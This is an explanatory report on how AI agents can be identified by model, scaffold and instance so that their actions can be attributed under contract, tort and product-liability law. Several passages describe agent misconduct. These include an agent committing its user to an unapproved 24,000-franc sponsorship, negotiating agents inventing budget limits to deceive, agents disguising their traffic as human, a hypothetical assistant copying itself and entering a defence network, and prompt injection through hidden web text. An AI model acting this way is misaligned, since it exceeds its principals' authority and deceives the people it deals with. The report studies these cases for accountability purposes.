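# Identifying AI agents by model, scaffold and instance so that their actions can be attributed in law

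## What an AI agent consists of and who stands behind it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or online services to carry out a task, with limited human supervision. Agents write and run software, fill in web forms, place orders, answer customers and update business records. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025: 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 agents that operate a browser or a device, and 13 that automate work inside companies. When an agent damages something or agrees to a purchase, someone has to establish which agent acted, what it consisted of and for whom it acted. This is harder than with a human employee because an agent has no body, several organisations may have supplied its parts, and the parts can change from one task to the next.

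### Model, scaffold, instance and sub-agent

The model is the trained network that produces the agent's outputs. In today's agents it is usually a large language model, which by itself only responds to input with text and cannot open a file, place an order or recall last week's conversation. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) argues that a model becomes an agent only inside software that supplies, at minimum, memory to carry information from one call to the next and tools to act with. The simplest such software is a loop that passes the user's request to the model, carries out the action the model's output specifies, returns the result to the model and repeats.

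The scaffold is the software around the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a standardised comparison of agents, defines it as the prompts, tools and control logic with which a language model can solve tasks. Many engineers call it a "harness" instead. Some use "scaffold" for what they assemble before a run and "harness" for the program that executes it, but Gertler and colleagues found that the two phases overlap in practice, because the running program keeps rebuilding the prompt and the list of tools. For attribution, the two words can be treated as synonyms for everything that turns the model into an agent: the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's own), tools, memory, permissions and control code.

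A scaffold can be a good deal more than a loop. Gertler and colleagues divide it into eight functions and illustrate them with a research agent that works through a browser. Its scaffold

- plans the search and determines when to stop,
- selects what the model sees and keeps notes between steps,
- supplies tools for searching, opening pages and extracting text from PDFs,
- adds standing instructions, such as to prefer primary sources,
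- confines the agent to certain web domains and one project folder,
- allows searching freely but requires the user's approval before the agent signs in anywhere or submits a form,
- checks that the cited pages support the conclusions, and logs each tool call,
- saves progress and retries failed requests.

Claude Code, for example, is a product of the US company Anthropic that runs in a programmer's terminal, where it reads and edits files and executes commands. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the name "Claude Code" for the layer around the model, which is the scaffold. The Claude models are separate, and the user can pick one at the start of a session and switch to another partway through. The scaffold also loads a file of the user's instructions for the project, notes that the software saved during earlier sessions, and any extensions the user has installed. So two programmers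 who both use Claude Code may be running different models with different instructions, tools and permissions.

An instance is one particular running agent, with its own user and history of interaction. In Claude Code, an instance is a session. Each session has its own ID, starts without the conversation history of earlier ones, and leaves a log on the user's machine. A programmer can run several at once. Reopening an old session keeps its ID, while copying its history into a new branch creates a new ID. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which proposed identifiers for individual instances, uses nearly the same unit. It treats one user's chat session with ChatGPT as an instance and bases its rules for assigning identifiers on that unit. Because a user can change models partway through a session, the session ID alone does not identify which model was running when a given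 command was issued.

A sub-agent is an instance that another instance starts or engages to do part of a task. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes one as an isolated Claude instance that has its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and returns only its result. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each also has its own system prompt, tools and permissions, and may run on a different model, so that a cheaper model can do a file search for a more expensive one. A sub-agent's definition is a short piece of configuration that can come from the organisation's central settings, the command that launched the session, the project folder, the user's personal folder or a plug-in. If two definitions share a name, the software loads the one from the higher-priority source. The name "code-reviewer" in a log may therefore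 refer to different instructions on two machines in the same office.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) calls the distinction between an agent and a sub-agent "positional and not categorical", because the same program is an agent when a user calls on it and a sub-agent when another agent does. The document is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and it has no formal standing there yet. It also allows for a sub-agent that belongs to a different company from the agent that engages it, a case that Claude Code's helpers do not illustrate.

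Models and scaffolds combine freely. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model inside several versions of Claude Code and also inside OpenCode, Pi and DeepSeek's own harness. One scaffold can also run many companies' models. *Scientist World* (2026), a test environment for AI scientists, ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in those companies' own scaffolds and most other companies' models in Claude Code, through a gateway that imitates Anthropic's interface. An agent that runs in Claude Code therefore need not contain Claude. There is no inherent limit on how many instances of one combination can run side by side. Training V4.1-Flash required millions of isolated computing environments at once for agents to work in.

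An agent's behaviour depends on the combination of model and scaffold. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile-programming tasks in which the model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% inside the scaffold OpenCode and 12% inside another, Cursor. The comparison did not equalise computing effort, so the scaffold's design may not account for the whole gap. Still, a finding that "Claude did it" is an incomplete description of the agent because it leaves out the scaffold.

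### The people behind each layer

The model developer trains the model, and the scaffold developer writes the software around it. The deployer runs the agent, and the principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The principal is often the user who types the request, but an office worker who tells an agent to order supplies is normally acting for an employer, who is then the principal.

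One company can hold several of these roles, as the following arrangements show.

| Agent | Model developer | Scaffold developer | Deployer | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, on computers it hosts | The user |
| HubSpot Breeze agent | OpenAI | HubSpot, with settings from the business customer | The business customer, on HubSpot's platform | The business customer |
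| Claude Code with another company's model | The other company | Anthropic, with the user's additions | The person or firm that runs it | That person or firm, or its client |
| Home-run agent with a downloaded model | The original developer, plus anyone who modified the model | Whoever wrote the software, plus the user | The user | The user |

Few cases are as simple as ChatGPT Agent. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, most rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and only the leading AI companies and the Chinese developers run their own models. Nine agents let the customer choose among model providers. Seven have a published scaffold that outsiders can inspect and adapt. Customers of HubSpot, which sells software for sales and customer service, create agents by filling in templates, and the finished agent can start working whenever a database record changes.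 Staufer and colleagues call such an agent a joint product of the platform and the business customer, in which neither fully controls or sees the other's contribution. For example, the customer cannot inspect the model, and HubSpot cannot foresee everything the customer will use the agent for.

Chains of deployers and downloadable models can add to the parties behind an agent. Chan and colleagues note that deployers can form chains in which one company runs a system for a second, which modifies it and serves it to a third. Some developers also release a model's weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of research by an international group of experts, points out that people can then use and modify the model without the original developer's oversight or control. Naming the developer still correctly identifies where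 the model came from, but may be of very little help in establishing who could have prevented the harm.

### Identification, attribution and liability

Suppose an agent sends a customer's medical file to the wrong address. Identification establishes the facts of which instance sent the file, which model and scaffold it used, and which clinic was running it. Attribution is the legal finding that the sending counts as the clinic's own action. Liability is the question of whether the clinic must pay, which may depend on how careful it was or on the terms of its contracts. A claim can still fail at attribution or liability after identification succeeds.

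Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe in *How to Count AIs* that the law may or may not hold a human liable when an AI causes harm, but that where it should, finding the person in charge has to come first. They call this link from an action to a human principal "thin" identity, as distinct from a "thick" identity that would mark off the agent itself as a lasting unit. On the technical side, Gertler and colleagues similarly note that attributing an action to an agent requires identifying the system that acted, which they take to be the combination of model and scaffold. That combination explains behaviour well enough, but it does not identify a person by itself, because thousands of instances with the same model and scaffold may be working for different principals.

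Contract law has the same difficulty. In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting as a template for national legislation. It defines an automated system as a computer system that can act without requiring human review or intervention. This definition covers the whole system without distinguishing between model, scaffold and instance. According to a UNCITRAL working paper on the Model Law, it may be difficult to trace an autonomous system's output to the will of a particular party, which has led to doubts about the validity of contracts formed by automation.

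### Identifiers, attributes and credentials

An identifier is a string that refers to one thing, such as a model version or an instance. It need not carry any information, so it can be a random number. An attribute is information attached to the identifier. Chan and colleagues compare this to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one aeroplane and lets a regulator look up its maintenance and incident history. For an agent, useful attributes might include the deployer's name, a description of the system, past incidents and the identifiers of any sub-agents it started.

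Anyone can copy an identifier, so a third element is needed, a credential, which is a signed statement that its holder can present to prove an identity or a permission. On the web, the domain name is an identifier, and the certificate that a browser checks before it opens a secure connection is a credential. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose the same separation for agents. Each agent would have an identifier and a separate, short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key that the agent's software generates and keeps. A thief who copied the credential without the key could not use it. Even with a sound credential, the attributes may be wrong, because a deployer can sign an identifier properly and attach an out-of-date description of the system to it.

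### Why existing identifiers fall short

Agents already leave traces with the services they use. Chan and colleagues compare nine existing identity-like systems with the instance identifiers they propose. Some of the nine serve a different purpose. A watermark indicates that content came from an AI but not which system produced it, and a CAPTCHA (a puzzle visitors solve to prove they are human) detects a machine without identifying it. API keys and user accounts are closer to the proposed instance identifiers.

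An API key, or token, is a secret string that a program sends with each request so that the service can check which customer is calling. Chan and colleagues object that keys usually belong to a user or a device, and that they do not identify anyone across different services. Two agents of one user may share a key at a hotel-booking site, while a single agent will have unrelated keys at that site and at an airline. A user account likewise does not distinguish between agents that the same person is running. An account may be enough to find the customer, but it is of little use for finding which instance acted or what that instance consisted of.

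An IP address is the number a network uses to deliver data to a connection. An agent on a laptop shares its public address with the other people and programs in the household, and agents in a data centre may also share addresses. Staufer and colleagues found that 6 of their 30 agents explicitly use residential or local addresses and give websites a browser name resembling Chrome's, so that their traffic looks like a person's. In a scenario from Chan and colleagues, an agent malfunctions and spams one discussion forum after another. A forum can revoke the agent's key and block its address, but the agent can carry on at the next service, where nothing connects it with the earlier trouble. In a second scenario, about scam telephone calls, Chan and colleagues concede that police could use IP addresses to trace the callers through internet providers, and that instance identifiers might only save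 them time.

An agent can give its AI system's name in a request to a service, but, as Chan and colleagues point out, any attacker can write the same name. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this weakness in their opening story. In 2030, a user lets an assistant improve the home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and brings in agents based on other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs show that something called "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections, and nobody claims it. The name suggests a model family, though even that could be false, and it doesn't identify the user or deployer.

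### A cheap flight

Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a hypothetical case with lower stakes and a clearer chain of agents. A user asks an AI agent to book a cheap flight. It contacts a booking agency's AI agent, which contacts an airline's AI agent. The user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket and wants a refund, but cannot tell which of the three agents was at fault.

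## What the law must establish to attribute an agent's action

The traveller with the unwanted business-class ticket could try several legal claims, each depending on different facts. To escape the contract, the traveller would have to dispute whose agent accepted the fare, or show that the airline ought to have noticed a mistake. A negligence claim requires proof that a person or company was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss. Product liability requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness, and it does not cover every kind of loss. Only some of these claims require identifying which model, scaffold or instance was at fault.

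### Contracts

The main state law on electronic contracts in the United States is the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Under section 14, two parties' software can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what the software did. The drafters reasoned that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

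Under section 9, an electronic record, such as an order, is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", which can be proved in any way. The drafters counted the acts of a person's software, like those of employees, as the person's own. If a shop's computer orders new stock when the shelves run low, the shop has placed the order. Passwords, cryptographic keys and other security procedures count as evidence, and a business may need them to answer a claim that a hacker sent the order. A weak procedure is still evidence but carries less weight. To hold the traveller to the ticket, an airline therefore has to connect the agent to the traveller, and the account, payment card and email address may be enough. It does not have to know the agent's model or scaffold.

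UETA gives the traveller little help with the mistake itself. Section 10 lets an individual cancel after making an error with another party's software if the software gave no chance to correct it. The individual must also report the error promptly, return whatever they received and have had no benefit from it. The section covers only human errors, so if the traveller's own agent picked business class, the ordinary law of mistake applies.

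The United Nations Model Law on Automated Contracting takes a similar approach. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Without one, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take it. UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law explains that this means the person with the strongest link to the action, and lists factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The action can be attributed to that person even if they did not know about the individual steps or the result was unexpected. For the flight, these factors probably point to the traveller, even if another company hosts the agent. Article 7 does not settle whether a message came from the traveller's agent or an impostor. The guide treats that separately, as a matter of authentication.

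Article 8, which countries may leave out, gives limited protection against unexpected actions, including those caused by programming errors or a third party's interference. The airline could not rely on the purchase if the traveller could not reasonably have expected it and the airline knew, or should have known, that the traveller did not expect it. An airline that received only an order for a business-class seat would have little reason to suspect a mistake. The traveller would have a better argument if the booking agency's agent had passed on the request for a cheap flight. The outcome could therefore depend on the content of the messages between the agents, even though nobody disputes whose agents they were.

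*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a real dispute over an agent's action, which *The New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman told the organisers that he could not pay. They threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

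Heyneman was clearly the principal, but it was unclear whether the sponsorship was within the agent's authority. He had authorised the agent to approach people. For Yao, the crucial question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan Heyneman shared or a route the agent chose and never put to him. Even if an agent lacks actual authority, its principal may have to honour a deal under the doctrine of apparent authority, which applies when the principal's own words or conduct led the other side reasonably to believe that the agent had permission. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that a firm that presents an AI system as authorised to make deals should not be able to disown them because "the AI went too far". On that approach, a court would need evidence of both Heyneman's instructions to the agent and what he had led the organisers to believe.

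The best-known decision on an automated representative is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy, set out on another page of the website, did not allow applications after travel.

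Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal decided the dispute, which was over the price of a ticket, under negligent misrepresentation, a tort (civil wrong). Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline made it negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

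A screenshot was enough to prove what the chatbot had said. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was, and the tribunal did not need to know, because the answer appeared on the airline's own website. Attribution was unusually easy in this case. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and involved one company, whereas the traveller's request passed through three agents.

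### Agency and vicarious liability

A person harmed by an agent often has no contract with anyone behind it. Under vicarious liability, also called *respondeat superior*, an employer must pay for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The victim has to establish who the employer was, that the employee committed a wrong and that the act was within the scope of the job.

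Software has no employment contract, so a court would have to extend the rule by analogy. Gervais and Nay argue that it should. In their view, a principal who delegates discretion takes the risk of how the agent will use it, and an AI agent's greater autonomy strengthens the case for holding the principal responsible. They suggest that the system prompt could define the scope of the "employment". An agent told to "negotiate the best available terms" would have a wide scope, so its deployer could be liable for a wider range of its actions. The victim would then need to know who deployed the agent and what its system prompt contained when it acted.

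Employers are generally not liable for what workers do while away from their work on personal business, which lawyers call a "frolic". Yao applies this idea to agents that change their own intermediate goals or take unapproved actions without checking with the user, and pairs it with strict product liability as a possible route. A court would need a log of the whole interaction, not just a record of the final action, to find the point where the agent left its authorised task.

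### Negligence and California's AB 316

Negligence depends on a person's or company's own conduct. The claimant must prove a duty of care, a failure to meet it, a loss, and a sufficient causal link between the failure and the loss. When an agent causes harm, the failure may have happened months earlier, for example when a developer skipped a test or a deployer gave the agent more permissions than it needed. The claimant has to connect that decision to the version and settings that were running at the time of the harm.

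Foreseeability is also difficult to establish. Yao points out that a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce from a new input, and a user cannot predict the path an agent will take to carry out a vague instruction. Some scholars answer that courts can consider the risk more generally, because this type of failure is foreseeable even if a particular one is not. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care but objects that it does not settle how to divide fault among several parties.

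California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316 and in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. The rule was largely preventive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, cited Air Canada as a defendant that had tried this argument, but cited none that had succeeded with it.

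Under AB 316, claimants still have to prove every element of their case, as the committee noted, so the developer or user is not automatically liable. The enacted text expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault, which the business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared the bill would also exclude. A developer can therefore still argue that the deployer disabled a safety check, or that no reasonable company could have foreseen the accident.

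The law is less clear when several firms' agents work together. Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, imagines that company X's agent passes a task to company Y's, which calls company Z's, and the interaction of all three causes harm. Srinivasan argues that AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence. The wording seems broad enough to cover each company whose AI the claimant blames, so none of them could use its own agent's autonomy as a defence. But X could still blame Y and Z, and the statute has no rule for dividing the loss. It is also uncertain whether X "used" Z's agent if nobody at X chose it or knew about it. Srinivasan stresses that without a record of what passed between the agents at each handoff, a court would have little basis for apportioning fault.

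### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. It also brings AI and other software into scope (Inside Privacy). Manufacturers can be liable for faulty updates and for failing to supply security updates while they still control the software (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A company that sells an agent under its own brand is among those liable (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). A victim may therefore need only the brand name to choose a defendant.

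The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component became part of the product under the manufacturer's control and made the product defective. A model inside a finished agent seems to fit this description. The victim could sue the company whose name is on the agent, and that company could then try to recover the money from the model's developer. The rule fits less well when an agent engages another company's agent during a task. Srinivasan makes this point about American component-parts law, which assumes that somebody chose the parts in advance.

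The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Under article 9, courts can order a company to disclose evidence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that they can also require the evidence to be accessible and understandable, where this is appropriate and proportionate. A company might therefore have to compile and organise material rather than hand it over as it stands. This would help with an agent's logs, which can be very hard for an outsider to interpret. However, courts cannot order a company to produce a log it never kept.

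The Directive also contains rebuttable presumptions covering both the defect and the causal link, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*. The one in article 10(4) helps a claimant who faces "excessive difficulties" because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the company can then try to disprove it. A person injured by an agent might therefore succeed without explaining what went wrong inside the model.

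The Directive would not help the traveller whose agent bought an overpriced plane ticket. It covers damage to natural persons, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* sets out, but ActuIA emphasises that this does not include money lost through an agent's decisions. Someone could claim if an agent injured them or destroyed their private photographs. The traveller would instead have to rely on contract or national negligence rules.

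The Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 (a correction in May 2026 moved the date by one day). The old rules may still govern an agent released earlier, so the parties may need to establish which version acted and when the company released it.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and many are behind. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation, seven that had taken only initial steps and five with no known progress. Januschewsky reported on 4 December that Austria's government had still not put its bill before parliament. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company, and courts must apply existing national law, reading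 it in line with the Directive as far as they can. The law may also differ between countries that finish on time. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" test, and Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits it.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, with a rebuttable presumption of causation in cases about AI, but later withdrew it. In an October 2026 interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal. Later that month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back. For now, whether a European who loses only money because of a careless deployer can recover the loss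 depends on national law.

### Four causes of one wrong ticket

The same ticket could result from a defective model, a carelessly built scaffold, a hijacked instance or a bad instruction. The table gives an example of each, with the person the traveller would most likely pursue and the identifier that would help to prove the cause.

| Fault | How it could lead to the wrong ticket | Likely defendant | Identifier that would show it |
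|---|---|---|---|
| Defective model | The model misreads a business-class fare code as economy | The model developer, or the company that sold the agent | The model version, so that experts can test whether the error recurs in other scaffolds |
| Careless scaffold | The software buys non-refundable tickets without asking for confirmation | The scaffold developer, or a deployer that switched confirmation off | The scaffold version and its settings at the time of purchase |
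| Hijacked instance | Hidden text on a web page steers the agent to the expensive fare, or a thief uses its credential | The hijacker, or a company whose poor security let the hijacker in | The instance identifier, tied to a log of what the agent read and which credential it used |
| Bad instruction | The traveller asks for a comfortable seat and sets no price limit | Usually nobody, so the traveller bears the cost | A record that links the instance to its principal and the original request |

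Any of the three agents in the chain could have any of these faults, which gives twelve possibilities before counting combinations, and combinations are likely. For example, hidden text on a web page does less damage if the scaffold requires the traveller to confirm the purchase, so if it didn't, the hijacker and the scaffold's developer may both have contributed.

An identifier is also only part of the evidence needed. A model version establishes which model was running, but someone still has to show that the model was defective and that the defect led to the purchase. When the question is whether an instruction was bad, its wording matters more than any identifier. If the traveller asked for a "cheap flight", as in the original example, the instruction looks reasonable and the next step is to examine the agents.

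If the airline can show that the traveller's agent made the booking, it can usually keep the fare whether the fault lay in the model, the scaffold or the instruction. The traveller then has to find out which was at fault to recover the money from someone else. A hijacked instance is the exception, because if a thief placed the order with a stolen credential, the traveller can argue under UETA that the order was not the traveller's act. This is harder to argue when the traveller's own agent followed instructions in hidden text, because the agent was still the traveller's tool.

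### When nobody can single out the wrongdoer

In the United States, a claimant who does not know the defendant's name can often sue a "John Doe", a procedure that predates AI agents, and ask the court to order other companies to disclose what they know. An internet provider, a payment company or the agent's host might have an account name or address. The claimant then replaces "John Doe" with the real name. This works only if the trail leads to a company that still has the records. If an agent runs on a home computer with a downloaded model, there may be no host to ask.

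Other legal rules can help a claimant who knows all the possible wrongdoers but not which one caused the harm. Joint and several liability lets a claimant collect the whole loss from any one of several parties, who then settle the shares among themselves, but it applies only if those parties are already liable, and many American states have restricted it. Yao refers to an American rule that extends liability to someone who pursues a common plan with a wrongdoer or gives the wrongdoer substantial help. Three companies whose agents only exchange messages about a flight would not normally have a common plan to do wrong.

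Alternative liability goes further by shifting the burden of proof to the defendants. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove which hunter had fired it, so the California Supreme Court held each liable unless he could show that the shot was not his. Both hunters had been negligent, and both were before the court. The traveller's case is weaker because two of the three companies may have done nothing wrong.

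Another California case, *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), is closer in this respect. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The court required those who had been in charge of the patient to explain what had happened, even though some of them were probably blameless. A traveller who delegates a booking also cannot see what happens. But the hospital staff had accepted responsibility for an unconscious patient, whereas the airline's agent may have been dealing with the traveller's agent as an opposing party.

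California courts have also divided liability by market share. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the claimant's mother had taken a drug that many companies made to the same formula, and nobody could tell which company had made her pills. Manufacturers had to pay in proportion to their sales unless they could show that they had not made the pills. This rule would be difficult to apply to agents. Unlike the pills, agents differ in their models, scaffolds and instructions, so a developer's market share may be a poor measure of the risk that its agents created.

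Shifting the burden of proof may be the most practical of these tools when one company holds the records. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. The tribunal assumed that any such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of about C$380 per flight. Gervais and Nay would let courts draw a similar inference against a defendant that controls an agent's deployment but cannot explain its behaviour. For chains of agents, one option Srinivasan suggests, alongside shared or proportional liability, is a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. These rules would give companies a reason to keep good records, because a company that could not show what its agent did would be more likely to lose.

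A victim often does not need to know which component or agent was at fault, as long as one known party is responsible for all the likely causes. Moffatt did not have to identify the chatbot's model, and a person injured by a branded product can sue the brand owner. The company that pays will still want to know what was at fault so that it can recover its money from a supplier. Identification is necessary when different parties are responsible for the possible causes and no rule shifts the burden, or when nobody knows who was running the agent.

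### Attribution without a legal person, and the limits of tracing

Gervais and Nay argue that courts can deal with AI agents through existing doctrine, without making them legal persons. They separate three questions that people often confuse: whether an AI has legal status and rights, to whom the law attributes its conduct, and how society should manage the risk. A court can attribute an agent's conduct to a company without deciding that the agent has a mind. The law already does something similar with corporations, which have no minds but can commit crimes, and with dangerous animals, whose owners have to pay for the harm the animals do.

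Gervais and Nay support this with two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to set up a web server while the researchers introduced obstacles such as missing software and permission errors. Over 50 trials, it changed its methods but never its goal, even when it gave up. In the second, two agents negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions. They reached agreement every time, added terms that nobody had specified, and invented budget limits to gain an advantage. Gervais and Nay conclude that agents can behave purposefully in ways that courts already use as evidence of intent, and that a deployer should expect surprises, including deception. The experiments took place in controlled settings, and Claude Code designed and ran them with little human steering. The results help to show why a principal should bear the risk of an agent's choices, but the experiments did not test whether an outsider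 could find the principal.

Some critics object that attributing conduct in this way in effect grants the AI legal personhood. Gervais and Nay reply that attribution applies to one legal purpose at a time. Conduct that makes a company liable in tort need not meet the requirements of criminal law, and the AI gains no right to own property or to sue. The human or company remains liable. Gervais and Nay also argue that making the AI itself responsible would achieve little when nobody can meaningfully fine or deter it. Proposals for agent-run corporations try to address this problem.

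Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, doubt that tracing will work at all. They describe modern agents as partly random, shaped by continuing interaction with the user, and able to adapt to new situations. For example, a user might ask for a report on the costs of reducing carbon emissions, and the agent might shift its focus to the ethics of adapting to climate change after reading recent research. The user might then revise the request. After several rounds, it may be practically impossible to tell which choices came from the human and which from the machine. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the law should then treat the two contributions as equivalent instead of trying to separate them. In tort, they would replace the search for causes with strict or no-fault liability for enterprises or whole sectors.

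This argument is strongest where a court has to divide fault between a user and a developer. It is weaker for contracts, because UETA and the Model Law attribute an agent's action to a person regardless of how much the machine contributed. The traveller's agent can therefore bind the traveller even if no one could separate the agent's choices from the traveller's. Mukherjee and Chang also limit their principle to cases where the origin remains unclear "after reasonable provenance practices", which leaves a role for logs and identifiers. The dispute is partly about how much good records could reveal. Yao thinks an interaction log can often show where an agent departed from its task, while Mukherjee and Chang expect that in many cases no such point exists.

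Both approaches still need someone to hold responsible, whether a principal under agency law or an enterprise under enterprise liability. If an unknown person's agent empties a bank account, a legal rule treating the agent's choices as equivalent to the operator's does not help the victim. An industry-wide compensation fund could still pay the victim, but the operator would remain free to run the agent again.

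## Identifying the model

A traveller who blames a defective model for the business-class ticket has to show which model was running when the agent bought it. Several kinds of evidence could help, and they differ mainly in how much an investigator has to take on trust.

| Evidence | What goes in | What comes out | Who must be trusted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the agent reports | A question to the agent | A name | Whoever wrote the system prompt | Almost nothing |
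| Provider's version string | An ordinary request | A label, such as a dated model name | The provider and any reseller | Almost nothing |
| Signed hash of the weights | The weight files and the developer's public key | Match or no match | The developer, and whoever says these files were running | One pass through the files |
| Statistical test on outputs | Dozens to thousands of responses, plus the weights or reference samples | A verdict with an error rate | The source of the reference | Usually under a dollar |
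| Hardware attestation | The provider's software, on a suitable chip | A signed report of what was running | The chip maker and the attested software | Special hardware and the provider's cooperation |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | The weights, prompt and output | A proof that anyone can check | The mathematics and its implementation | Far more computation than the answer itself |

### Names and version strings

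*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) audits gateways, which resell access to many companies' models through one interface. The audit leaves out questions such as "What is your model version?" because a system prompt can dictate the answer, and the same model may answer differently through different gateways.

A version string is better evidence because the provider knows what it runs. However, names and weights don't always match one to one. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, found that catalogues routinely list the same weights under a dated name, a free-tier name and a rolling "latest" alias. The alias may point to different weights a month later, so a log entry containing "latest" is of little use without the provider's release history.

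Some providers also return a "system fingerprint", a code that typically changes when the underlying model does. Lin and colleagues held five 25-turn conversations with GPT-4o on each service. The official API returned a single fingerprint, while one gateway returned four. That gateway may have been switching models, but the fingerprints don't identify which models it switched to.

### Hashes and signatures

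A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single weight in a model's file produces a completely different string. If the developer signs the hash with its private key, anyone with the public key can check that the developer vouched for exactly those weights. If the police seize a home computer with a downloaded model on it, an examiner can hash the weight files and compare the result with the developer's signed value. A match practically proves which weights are on the disk, but someone still has to show that the agent was using those files when it acted.

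A hash cannot single out an agent because all agents that start from the same release share it, so *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a partial identifier. For the same reason, *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) gives each copy of an agent its own ID.

Hashes also can't show that two models are related. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) changes the weights, and so does quantisation, which stores them at lower precision so that the model needs less memory to run. Either change produces a hash that bears no resemblance to the old one, so a mismatch can't distinguish a quantised copy of the right model from another company's model. A changed hash also doesn't settle whether the modified model needs a new identifier.

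The customer of a hosted model never receives the weights, so they cannot hash them. A provider could attach the advertised model's hash to every response while running a cheaper model. It could also send only some requests to the advertised model, so the hash would be correct for those responses and wrong for the rest.

### Testing what a provider serves

Researchers have therefore tried to check hosted models by their outputs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) statistically compares two samples of responses, one from the provider's API and one from a trusted copy of the model. The test counts how often two responses have the same token (a word or piece of a word) in the same position. It flags the API if responses within each sample resemble each other more than they resemble responses in the other sample.

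In simulations, Gao and colleagues had models continue 25 Wikipedia passages about ten times each. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median power (the chance of catching a real change) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions. In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints, each one provider's service for one model, covering four Llama models and nine providers. The test flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1. A flag meant only that the outputs differed from those of Meta's published weights, which could be due to quantisation, a watermark or a badly implemented setting. Some endpoints deviated more than a completely different model would have.

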